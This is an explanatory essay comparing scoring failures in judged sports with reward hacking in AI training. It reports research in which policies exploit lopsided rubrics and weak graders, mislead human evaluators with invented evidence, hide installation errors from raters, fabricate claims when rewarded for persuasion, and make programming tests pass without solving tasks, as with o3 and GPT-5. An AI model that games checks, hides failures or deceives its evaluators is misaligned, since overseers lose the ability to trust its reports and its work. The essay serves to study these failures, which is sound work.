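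Some of the errors attributed to the strong grader may be mistakes by the panel. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel models did. The weak grader matched the experts less well, so the large increase in its exploitation rate is harder to attribute to mistakes by the panel.

Checking every new credit with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

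gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

They averaged these log-probabilities over the words and word fragments in each answer. The result is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without being prompted. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. In all four runs, the best point according to the gap was within 100 steps of the best point according to the panel. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

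### When the rubric is the problem

Using the strong grader did not solve every problem in the medical run. The three panel models compared answers from the policy before and after training. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier one on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

The judges without the rubric also scored particular qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average changed with training.

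| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained policy covered more of each subject, but its answers were 2.8 times as long on average and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the criteria for including something to meeting 42.5 per cent, but the share it met of those on truth and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

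Such lopsided rubrics are easy to write by accident. A doctor can list the six things a good answer about chest pain should mention, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might include.

The judges without a rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so they would be expected to mark down what the policy had learned. Patients might have valued completeness more. The comparison shows that the rubric and these judges rewarded different things, and the increase in false claims is a good reason to side with the judges. But the researchers didn't retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics, so they can't be sure that the weights caused the decline. They also ran each setting only once.

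The strong grader reduced the damage. In medicine, the judges' overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Misapplied rules and missing rules

Skating has examples of both failures. In the women's short programme at the 2018 Olympics, Elizabet Tursynbaeva of Kazakhstan landed a jump combination right at the halfway point, and officials at first gave her no bonus. The referee and technical controller reviewed the timing, decided in her favour, and raised her score from 57.95 to 58.82. The officials had misapplied the rule, which stayed the same.

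The skater lost points through that mistake, whereas a policy gains from mistakes in its favour. The step-sequence feature, with its many conditions, is a closer match. If a technical panel saw two difficult turns in one direction and gave the credit without checking for turns in the other direction, it would be making the AI graders' most common mistake. Skaters who noticed would have a reason to practise only half of the requirement. More careful officials would remove that reason, as a stronger grader would for a policy.

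Zagitova's bonus is an example of a missing rule. The officials correctly applied the 10 per cent to all seven jumping passes, and a perfect panel would have given her the same points. The bonus rule set no condition on what remained in the first half, just as a rubric may list six facts to include without mentioning length. More accurate grading can't fix a missing rule, and it might make the problem worse by rewarding the wrong thing more reliably.

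Both scoring systems had a way to counter the excess but gave it too little weight. Skating judges could lower the composition mark, but taking a full point off it removed only 1.6 points from the free skate score, while Zagitova earned 4.61 from the bonus. The medical rubrics had some criteria about accuracy and unwanted content, but a policy could ignore them and still earn up to 90 per cent of the reward.

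## What happens when judges cannot see everything?

Even careful judges with good rules give the wrong score when they can't see a fault. An athlete can benefit from this by accident, as a snowboarder did at the 2022 Winter Olympics. In AI training, an accident that earns a higher score can become regular behaviour. Theory predicts that policies will learn to look better than they are when evaluators can't check the work. Several experiments support this, although the best-known one has serious flaws.

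### A knee instead of a board

In slopestyle, snowboarders perform tricks on rails and jumps. Max Parrot of Canada won the men's final in Beijing. On one jump he grabbed his knee instead of his board. Eurosport reported that still pictures showed his hand about an inch from the board. The Associated Press (2022) compared a missed grab to an extra step or a fall in a gymnastics floor routine.

In *All Rise*, an interview on the snowboarding website Whitelines, head judge Iztok Sumatic said that "we judged what we saw". Five of the nine scoring judges were watching the trick, and they had one camera angle on the jump. They could ask for a replay if they suspected a mistake, but the grab looked clean from that angle, so nobody did. They saw the other angle only after the score was in, when it was too late to change it.

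Parrot scored 90.96. Su Yiming of China took silver with 88.70, and Parrot's teammate Mark McMorris took bronze with 88.53. Business Insider reported that the error had cost Su the gold. Sumatic agreed only that the scores would have been different if the judges had seen the miss, and he said the rest of Parrot's run was still "insane". A penalty of more than 2.26 points would have put Su ahead, but nobody seems to have published a corrected score.

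Nothing suggests that Parrot meant to mislead anyone. The judges all made the same mistake because they saw the same picture, so dropping the highest and lowest marks would not have helped. The replay rule didn't help either, because judges request a replay only when something looks wrong.

### Performing for the view

Skaters and divers repeat the same movements for years in front of judges, so their technique could adapt to what those judges can see. In skating, this is most likely to happen in the rotation of jumps. A skater can make a jump easier by landing before the last turn is complete (under-rotation) or by turning the blade on the ice before take-off (pre-rotation). The technical panel looks for missing rotation in slow-motion replays, but slowing the video doesn't show the jump from another angle.

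The same missing rotation could be obvious in one part of the rink and hard to see in another, depending on the blade's angle to the camera. Suppose a distant camera near ice level films a blade 30 centimetres long. If the blade is side-on to the camera, turning it by 20 degrees shortens its apparent length only from 30 to 28 centimetres. If it points straight at the camera, the same turn increases its apparent length from almost nothing to 10 centimetres.

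A skater could place difficult jumps where the camera shows them least clearly. This could happen without planning, because a coach who kept the layouts that drew the fewest penalties might end up with the same programme. But the panel can also judge a jump from the position of the skater's body, and no study appears to have measured whether the camera's position affects where skaters place their jumps.

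Divers have a similar opportunity with the splash. The entry is over in a fraction of a second, and a small splash suggests that it was straight and vertical. Divers also learn to reduce the splash directly, by striking the water with flat hands and following through the hole this makes, so good hand technique might disguise a slight lean. However, judges value a clean entry for itself, so splash control is at most a weak example of reward hacking.

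### What judges miss

In *Judging the cross on rings*, Plessner and Schallies showed 40 judges and 40 laypeople photographs of gymnasts holding a cross, a position with the arms stretched out sideways. Several cameras had photographed each gymnast at the same moment from different angles. The participants estimated how far the arms were from horizontal, and the judges' errors grew as the view moved away from the front.

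The best viewing angle may depend on the position the gymnast is holding. *Influence of angle of view on judges' evaluations of inverted cross* tested 16 Greek judges on photographs of eight gymnasts performing the cross upside down. The judges were more precise at 45 degrees than at 0 or 90. Both experiments used still photographs, which are easier to study than a moving gymnast.

A judge with a good view can still miss errors by looking away. According to Heiniger and Mercier, this happens to novice gymnastics judges, who consult their scoresheets much more often than experienced international judges. International judges are also better at anticipating movements and noticing errors at the edge of their vision.

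In one experiment, ten novice, ten national and ten international judges watched two videos of a rhythmic gymnastics routine for five gymnasts. The novices looked away less than the others, but the international judges found more errors (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020, *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*). Even the best international judges reported only about 40 per cent of the true errors, according to *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics*.

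National and international judges also spent about as long looking at the errors they missed as at the errors they reported. Looking at an error wasn't enough for them to report it, perhaps because five gymnasts were moving at once.

The evidence on speed is weaker. Ziv and colleagues describe a study of beam routines that compared judges' verdicts with those of an expert who watched in slow motion. Nationally certified judges made half as many mistakes as local ones, but with only seven judges the difference could be due to chance. The judges didn't watch each routine at different speeds, so the study doesn't show how many errors slow motion would reveal.

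### The hand in front of the object

In 2017, researchers led by Paul Christiano trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

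Some of the hand's movements happened to look like grasping from that angle. Parrot's missed grab earned points once, but training made the hand's false grasps more common, as if a coach had told an athlete to repeat a mistake that scored well.

### More approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could fool people in a similar way. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

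The reading task used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments like those in the task. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated human checkers, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot.

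The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which model had produced each one. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but people approved of the outputs more often. The table also shows how often they accepted wrong outputs and how often they misjudged outputs overall.

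| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators took at least as much care with the RLHF-trained model's work as with the original model's. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

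The original reading model often undermined its own arguments, for example by defending one answer and then the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied more on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of those in the dataset. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests, but its error was easy to find because the code was clearly structured.

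To check whether the flawed rewards caused the problem, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true reward. The reading model earned points only for a correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People evaluated 160 of the original 250 questions, chosen at random. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, because training did not reward good explanations.

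### Was the training realistic?

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy was given only the beginning of each passage. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could do little except guess and argue well.

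Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both it and the policy the full passage. They also used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer policy but withheld the information again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended partly on the older model or other details of the set-up.

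They did not rerun the human evaluations or the task-specific version. They also found less severe problems in the programming task. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut off at the end because they were too long for the policy's input, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in RL, and that they had withheld the passage deliberately because people with little time can't check long documents either. But a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about training with an evaluator that sees very little than about ordinary RLHF. The improvement after the repair suggests that honest work can win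 when the evaluator can recognise it.

### Why hiding a failure pays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why an incomplete view creates these incentives. They assume that raters see only part of what happened, infer the rest, and score the performance they believe took place. RLHF then maximises how good the work looks to the rater on average, instead of how good it is.

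In one example, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add an instruction that hides error messages.

Suppose the rater values success at 11 points, stopping after the driver at 1, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −5. If the installation works half the time, the true average values are:

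- Normal installation: (0.5 × 11) + (0.5 × −4) = 3.5
- Installation with errors hidden: (0.5 × 11) + (0.5 × −5) = 3.0

A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. If the rater thinks such a log has a 10 per cent chance of concealing a failure, the rater will value it at (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −5) = 0.4 points. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (0.5 × 11) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 5.7 points, compared with 3.5 for honest logging, so training reinforces hiding. With these values, honest logging scores higher only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83 per cent likely.

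Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes raters overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's, and it looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require intent.

A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In another example, the agent may install a package that logs nothing when it succeeds. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the rater dislikes reading it. Suppose a success with an empty log is worth 6 points, a success with a long log 5, not trying 1, and a failure, which the log always shows, 0. The installation again works half the time. A trusting rater thinks an empty log means success 90 per cent of the time, while a sceptical rater puts it at 10 per cent.

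| Agent's choice | True value | Value to trusting rater | Value to sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 3.0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install with long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't install | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to do nothing when the rater is trusting, because silence looks like success. With the sceptical rater, it learns to produce the long log, even though a quiet installation would be better. Lang and colleagues call this second result overjustification, meaning that the agent does worse work to avoid being underrated. A snowboarder would do the same by choosing a grab that faces the camera over a better one on the far side.

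"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if RLHF learns the policy that looks best, and the truly best policy looks worse, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Training that accounts for what the rater can't see produced the best policy in three of four small test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, it failed because the ratings didn't contain enough information. This kind of training also requires knowing what the rater believes about what is hidden. Better cameras and sensors would reduce the need to guess at those beliefs.

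### Does the problem persist in newer models?

Experiments published in 2026 still find policies exploiting what an evaluator can't check, but mostly in small models with AI evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained in mathematics and reasoning on an evaluator's yes-or-no verdicts. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed during long training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to get "Yes" verdicts for wrong solutions, often by repeating the answer or stating that it was the only logical conclusion. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

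Rewarding persuasion directly can have a stronger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models acted as prosecutors in cases based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The models were allowed to use only the listed evidence, and their reward depended on how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also invented more in two other persuasion tasks they had not trained on.

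The models probably did not always know they were being deceptive. As training continued, they became worse at recognising invented claims, even when researchers asked about them outside the trial. Training them to detect invented claims did not reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few good examples and a penalty for dishonesty worked best.

The evidence on leading models is weaker. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 business simulation in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers, but the simulation doesn't show that training with a limited evaluator caused the behaviour. Nobody appears to have repeated Wen's human study with a leading 2026 model.

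A judge may also see the whole answer but not know enough to check it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs in which models of seven to eight billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually learned to give it only for that question. The judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

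A preference for how an answer looks spread much further. Rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs that tested this. Doubts about a whole category also spread. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy then refused to name 98 per cent of the other former states' capitals it had known.

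When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy could still correctly name 94 per cent of the capitals it had refused to name. The problem didn't show in its overall accuracy or refusal rate, so a developer would have had to test that category separately to find it.

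## Does measuring by machine end the gaming?

Taekwondo, fencing and amateur boxing each introduced a device to do part of the judge's job. In all three, athletes found they could win points with techniques their sport did not much value. A sensor is free of national bias and lapses of attention, but it counts only what it detects. Gymnastics and figure skating are being more cautious, using cameras to assist judges rather than replace them. Automatic tests in AI training have the same strengths and weaknesses as scoring devices in sport.

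### Taekwondo's electronic protectors

Taekwondo judges used to award a point when a kick hit the target, made a sound and had a visible impact. According to *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation*, accusations of favouritism and manipulation had become a huge problem by the early 2000s, so the sport adopted an electronic body protector.

Cho, Eom and Jang (2020) explain in *Comparison of Patterns of Skill Actions between Analog and Electronic Protectors* that the electronic protector awards a point when a kick lands on the scoring area with just enough force to activate the sensors. The version used at the 2012 Olympics had impact sensors in the vest and magnets in the footpads, and sensors were added to the headgear for the 2016 Games.

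Fighters learned how little force they needed to score. Critics call the resulting style "foot fencing", because it relies on light, rapid touches, mostly with the front leg, instead of powerful kicks. *From cumulative points to the 'Best of Three' system* (Almeida, Aedo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) also describes a "monkey kick" and a "scorpio kick", which are good at setting off the sensors but would do little in a real fight. According to PATU (2022), the Pan American taekwondo union, the "fencing kick" rarely won points from human judges but became an efficient attack once the sensors arrived.

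The style seems to have depended on the make of protector. An early Adidas system responded to compression, so fighters had to kick hard. Later systems from Daedo and KPNP used magnetic sensors, which rewarded speed and precise contact. Almeida and colleagues think this change helped foot fencing spread.

Cho and colleagues counted the kicks in 110 university matches, half at a 2011 championship without sensors and half at a 2012 championship with them. Fighters attempted about the same number of kicks at both, but in a different mix.

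| Type of kick | Share without sensors | Share with sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Roundhouse to the body | about 56% | 44.7% |
| Pushing kick to the body | about 11% | 19.3% |
| Turn kick to the body | about 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Double roundhouse to the body | about 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Any kick to the head | 10.4% | 19.8% |

Pushing kicks are simple and straight, while turn kicks are complex and rotational, so both changes fit the complaints about sensors. But the study didn't report front-leg kicks separately, and the two events differed in more than their equipment, since the first was a Korean championship and the second a world championship.

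The increase in head kicks is harder to interpret. The headgear had no sensors yet, so judges still scored those kicks by eye. New rules around that time also made a head kick worth three points instead of one. In the light weight division, the share of head kicks rose from 6.5 to 33.5 per cent, while in the heavy division it fell from 13.3 to 1.4 per cent. The new vest alone is unlikely to have caused such opposite changes.

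The share of kicks that scored was 32 per cent without sensors and 9.5 per cent with them. Sensor scoring may therefore have been much stricter than judges about ordinary kicks, even though it counted some feeble ones.

### How taekwondo responded

The federation has mostly kept the sensors and changed the rules around them. In 2017 it raised the value of a basic body kick from one point to two. Since 2022 the score has reset after each round, and the fighter who wins two rounds wins the match. Almeida and colleagues describe this as an attempt to discourage fencing and passive fighters who protect a lead. In 2022 PATU reported that a team was also working on the device itself, to help it distinguish kicks with the instep from kicks with the sole.

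The latest rules make a spinning kick to the head worth six points instead of five, according to *Sport-Specific Assessment for Change of Direction Ability in Taekwondo*. Punches had nearly disappeared under electronic scoring, and the rules also introduce sensors for them. The sensors measure a punch's impact and the judges assess its accuracy, and both are needed to award the point.

Fighters now spend more of their time attacking. Almeida and colleagues cite studies in which the ratio of time spent attacking to time spent skipping around was between 1:6 and 1:8 before 2008 and about 1:1.5 at the Tokyo Olympics. The ratio doesn't measure how hard they kick.

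The sensors haven't ended arguments either. At the 2024 Olympics, 44 per cent of coaches' video appeals changed the points. Coaches presumably appealed when they expected to win, so the overall error rate was probably much lower.

### Fencing's flick

In foil fencing, a hit is supposed to be a thrust with the point of the blade. Pressing a button on the tip breaks an electrical contact, and if the break lasts long enough, the scoring machine lights up. Until the mid-2000s, a break of just over one millisecond was enough.

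This let fencers score with a "flick", whipping the flexible blade so that it bent and the tip landed on the opponent's back or shoulder. A commission of fencing's world federation, the FIE (2003), complained that some foil fencers looked as though they were wielding an axe or fly fishing. It found that the machine registered hits even when the tip only dragged sideways along the opponent's jacket. The rough metallic fabric slowed the tip just enough to break the contact.

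To find a better setting, the commission wired fencers to two machines at once. One used the standard timing, and officials could adjust the other on the spot. With a minimum contact time of about 15 milliseconds, the adjustable machine rejected roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the badly executed hits. Both machines received the same hits, so the difference came from the setting. This comparison is cleaner than the one in taekwondo, where the fighters and events also differed.

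The commission recommended a contact time of 14 to 16 milliseconds, straighter blades and a button that took more force to press. It also wanted to shorten the "blocking time", the period after one fencer's hit in which the machine still accepts a hit from the other. For foil, this would fall from at least 700 milliseconds to 200. The machine would then show two lights less often, so referees would have fewer confusing exchanges to sort out.

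The commission proposed trying the changes at junior World Cups in the 2004-05 season, but they soon spread to senior events. Critics objected that the machine now missed many correct thrusts. Some errors like this are hard to avoid when a single time limit is used to separate good hits from bad ones. If thrusts pressed the button for 10 to 40 milliseconds and flicks for 2 to 20, a limit of 15 milliseconds would reject the shortest thrusts and accept the longest flicks. Moving the limit would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

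The trials also tested the new timing on fencers who had trained for the old one. Even then, 30 to 40 per cent of the bad hits registered, and fencers could practise flicks that kept the button pressed for longer. After the change, quick attacks against an opponent still preparing to attack reportedly became more common, because the flick to the back was a less reliable answer to them. No study appears to have counted flicks in competition before and after the change.

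### Boxing's buttons

Amateur boxing changed its scoring after the 1988 Olympics, where Roy Jones Jr. of the United States clearly outboxed Park Si-Hun of South Korea in a final but lost the decision. The president of the International Olympic Committee told the boxing federation to eliminate biased scoring or leave the Olympics. The Los Angeles Times' *Will the Computer Change the Face of the Amateur Game?* (1991) describes the new system. Five judges each had a red button and a blue one, and when a boxer landed a scoring blow, they pressed the button for that boxer. The computer counted the punch only if at least three judges pressed within one second.

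Boxing's device relied on judges to detect punches. It counted only those that several judges noticed at the same moment, which favoured the most visible ones. Suppose each judge independently has a 90 per cent chance of registering a clean jab and a 40 per cent chance of registering a short punch to the body. The chance that at least three of five judges register the punch is then 99 per cent for the jab and 32 per cent for the body punch. The jab is therefore about three times as likely to score, although a single judge is only a little over twice as likely to register it.

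Marco Sarfaraz, an engineer and boxing judge who supported the system, predicted from the start that boxers would throw more straight punches and harder jabs, because judges would struggle to see every punch in a close-range combination and press the button for each in time. Coaches feared that speed and finesse would disappear.

At the 1992 Olympics, two boxers hit their opponents hard enough for the referee to stop the action and count to eight, yet neither scored a point in the round. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Still a Few Bugs in System* (1992), 12 boxers had gone home without a point after the first 104 bouts. The American Vernon Forrest thought the scoring system favoured fighting from long range. He had watched his teammate Chris Byrd win 21–3 that way, with few blows that looked clean, and planned to "fight like Chris".

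Over the next two decades, people mocked the sport as "fencing with gloves", according to the Associated Press' *With a new scoring system, boxing ready for an Olympic fight* (2016). Judges rewarded harmless jabs over combinations and body shots because jabs were easier to see, and boxers held each other more. The American heavyweight Cam F. Awesome had built his style around landing light scoring blows. Knockouts also became rarer after the buttons arrived, although about as many bouts as before ended early when referee stoppages and injuries are also counted.

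The federation abandoned the count in 2013 and adopted the professional system, in which judges normally give the winner of each round ten points and the loser nine or fewer. Tom Virgets, a federation official, said of the old system that "we changed the sport". He was defending the new rules, so his account needs support from counts of what boxers did.

*Comparison of amateur boxing before and after the 2013 rules change* (2018) examined video of 29 Olympic bouts from before the change and 50 world championship bouts from after it. Boxers threw and landed fewer punches under the new rules. They also threw fewer at the body, although the old button scoring had supposedly discouraged body punches. They moved their feet 20 per cent more, stepping in to punch from long range and then away again. But men also stopped wearing headguards in 2013, which may have made them more cautious, so the study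 can't isolate the effect of the new scoring.

Returning to judgement also brought back disagreement between judges. *Consistency of Judging Under the World Boxing 10-Point Must Scoring System* (Munda, Kuvačić and colleagues, 2026) analysed 94 men's bouts from the 2025 world championships and estimated the reliability of one judge's score at 0.62 to 0.69, depending on the round. This means that 31 to 38 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between judges and other unexplained disagreement, rather than from differences between the rounds they scored.

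### Gymnastics cameras and the straight body

Gymnastics now uses a machine alongside its judges. The Judging Support System, made by the Japanese company Fujitsu, films a routine from several directions and estimates the position of the gymnast's joints. According to the federation, the system breaks the movement into common motions and recognises an element as a particular combination of them. The first version relied on sensors, but by the 2023 world championships Fujitsu had replaced these with cameras and extended the system to all ten men's and women's apparatus.

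R&D World, a trade publication, reports that the system learned from 8,000 routines and identifies about 2,000 elements with 90 per cent accuracy compared with human judges. That figure measures agreement with judges, so it can't show whether the machine or the judge was right when they disagreed. It would also be too low for unsupervised use. If the system had a 90 per cent chance of identifying each element correctly, independently of the others, it would get all eight elements of a men's routine right only 43 per cent of the time.

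The system can calculate both difficulty and execution scores. In competition, though, it has mainly supported the difficulty judges, who remain responsible for their score. FIG's men's technical committee planned to extend this use at the 2025 world championships and start using a real-time version in 2026.

The 2026 gymnastics world championships in Rotterdam led to a dispute about machine measurement of body position in vaults. In *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position* (2026), the coach and blogger Rick McCharles wrote that Ellie Black, Carlos Yulo and others had expected credit for vaults they performed as they normally do. A vault with a straight body is usually worth more than the same vault with the hips or knees bent, but every gymnast has to bend the knees to land. McCharles asked whether the federation should change how much of the flight a gymnast must spend in the required position.

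In *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), McCharles supported the experiment but said the software can't yet analyse curved lines of the body. He also called it unfair to downgrade positions that judges had accepted only weeks earlier. He assumed the software caused the downgrades, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of the judges' decisions with and without it. Hardy Fink, a veteran judging expert, left Rotterdam with similar worries and sent the federation a long list of concerns and possible improvements, according to *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026).

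If McCharles is right about the cause, the machine may have revealed that judges had always been more lenient than the written rule. Gymnasts had trained to meet the judges' looser standard. Exact measurement would give them a reason to train to the written limit instead, and to hold a straight body only as long as the software requires.

Morinari Watanabe, president of the federation (now called World Gymnastics), told The Athletic that he hopes to use AI in judging at the 2028 Olympics to reduce scoring errors, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026).

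### Skating's support tool

Figure skating is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, the ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) announced that AI and computer vision would support judges in the 2026-27 season, after two years of work behind the scenes. The federation might later build the tools into the formal scoring system. A month later, the ISU's report on its congress described help with officiating as a "long-term objective" of Smart Vision, Swiss Timing's camera system. ISU (2026) said the system was already providing information about skaters' performances. Neither announcement gives an accuracy figure or specifies which decisions the cameras will inform.

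Jump rotation would be a natural place to start, because several cameras could measure it anywhere on the rink. People would still need to judge composition and expression. More precise measurement of jumps could then make skaters concentrate even more on them, unless the federation adjusted the points to compensate.

### When a program awards the reward

AI developers use a counterpart to the electronic protector in mathematics and programming, where they often replace the human rater or LLM judge with a program that checks the work. The program may compare a final answer with the known one, or run the policy's code against a set of tests. In the simplest version, the policy gets a reward of 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails.

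The length, flattery or familiar style of an answer doesn't affect such a checker, so it avoids many of the biases of LLM judges. But tests cover only a few of the situations a program has to handle. A policy can write code that passes the tests and fails in other cases, much as a fighter can set off a sensor without a powerful kick. The programming model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two easy tests did much the same.

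A policy may also be able to tamper with the check and pass without doing the task. Similarly, officials at the 1976 Olympics disqualified the Soviet pentathlete Boris Onishchenko for rigging his sword to register hits that never landed.

Hard tasks make both kinds of shortcut more likely to spread. Suppose a policy finds a shortcut in 2 per cent of its attempts. On an easy task that it solves properly 60 per cent of the time, shortcuts make up about 3 per cent of the rewarded attempts. On a hard task that it solves properly 1 per cent of the time, they make up two-thirds. Training on the hard task therefore mostly reinforces the shortcut, even though neither the policy nor the checker is different.

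In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to make the tests pass without solving the problem. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, reports that the behaviour became widespread before they fixed the weaknesses in the tests.

Finished models also game their scoring, at rates that depend heavily on the task. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published figures for OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The model gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks the model could read the whole scoring program, much as a fencer with a scoring machine at home could study how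 it works, and METR suggested that this explained the gap.

In October 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured the behaviour more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant the model had put the test ahead of the instructions. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. This result can't be used to estimate how often the model cheats in ordinary work, because these tasks left no honest way to pass. The model may also have passed some tests because it took them to be what the user really wanted.

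Both sets of figures describe models that newer ones have replaced, and the rates may have changed since.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate in *ImpossibleBench* close to zero, because a model can't fit its code to a test it can't see. Hiding them works less well in training, because the policy is still rewarded whenever its work passes. Over thousands of tasks, it can learn what the hidden tests tend to check, just as Mahmoud's policy learned to satisfy rubrics it had never seen.

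## Do panels, trimmed averages and checks on judges work?

Most judged sports still rely on people, and they usually guard against a bad judge by appointing several. A panel with trimmed averages limits the harm one biased judge can do. It protects much less against two judges who lean the same way, and it can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. Skating also tried hiding which judge gave which mark, but this doesn't seem to have reduced bias. Scoring the judges themselves looks more promising, although it can encourage them to copy one another. AI developers who use several reward models or raters face much the same limits.

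### The 2002 scandal

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze of Russia beat Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada in pairs skating, although most observers thought the Canadians had skated better. Five of the nine judges put the Russians first, which was enough to win under the 6.0 system. According to Zitzewitz, the French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, indicated afterwards that her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dance. She later retracted this. AP reports that an investigation found her guilty of misconduct and led to her suspension. The Canadians received gold medals too, and the Russians kept theirs.

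Majority rule protects a result well against a minority of judges. On a panel of nine, a pair that five judges put first wins even if the other four put it last. But when the panel splits five to four, changing one majority vote changes the winner, which gives people a reason to buy that vote.

Starting in the 2002-03 season, the ISU responded by enlarging the panels, no longer revealing which judge gave which mark, and having a computer choose at random which judges' marks counted. It introduced the new points system, which used trimmed means, at some events in 2003-04 and at the rest in 2004-05.

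Under the new system, a panel might have 12 judges. The computer dropped three judges' marks at random and calculated the trimmed mean from the other nine. The ISU argued that this made a fix less certain to succeed, because conspirators couldn't know whose marks would count. If two of the 12 judges conspired, both their marks would count 55 per cent of the time and neither would count 5 per cent of the time.

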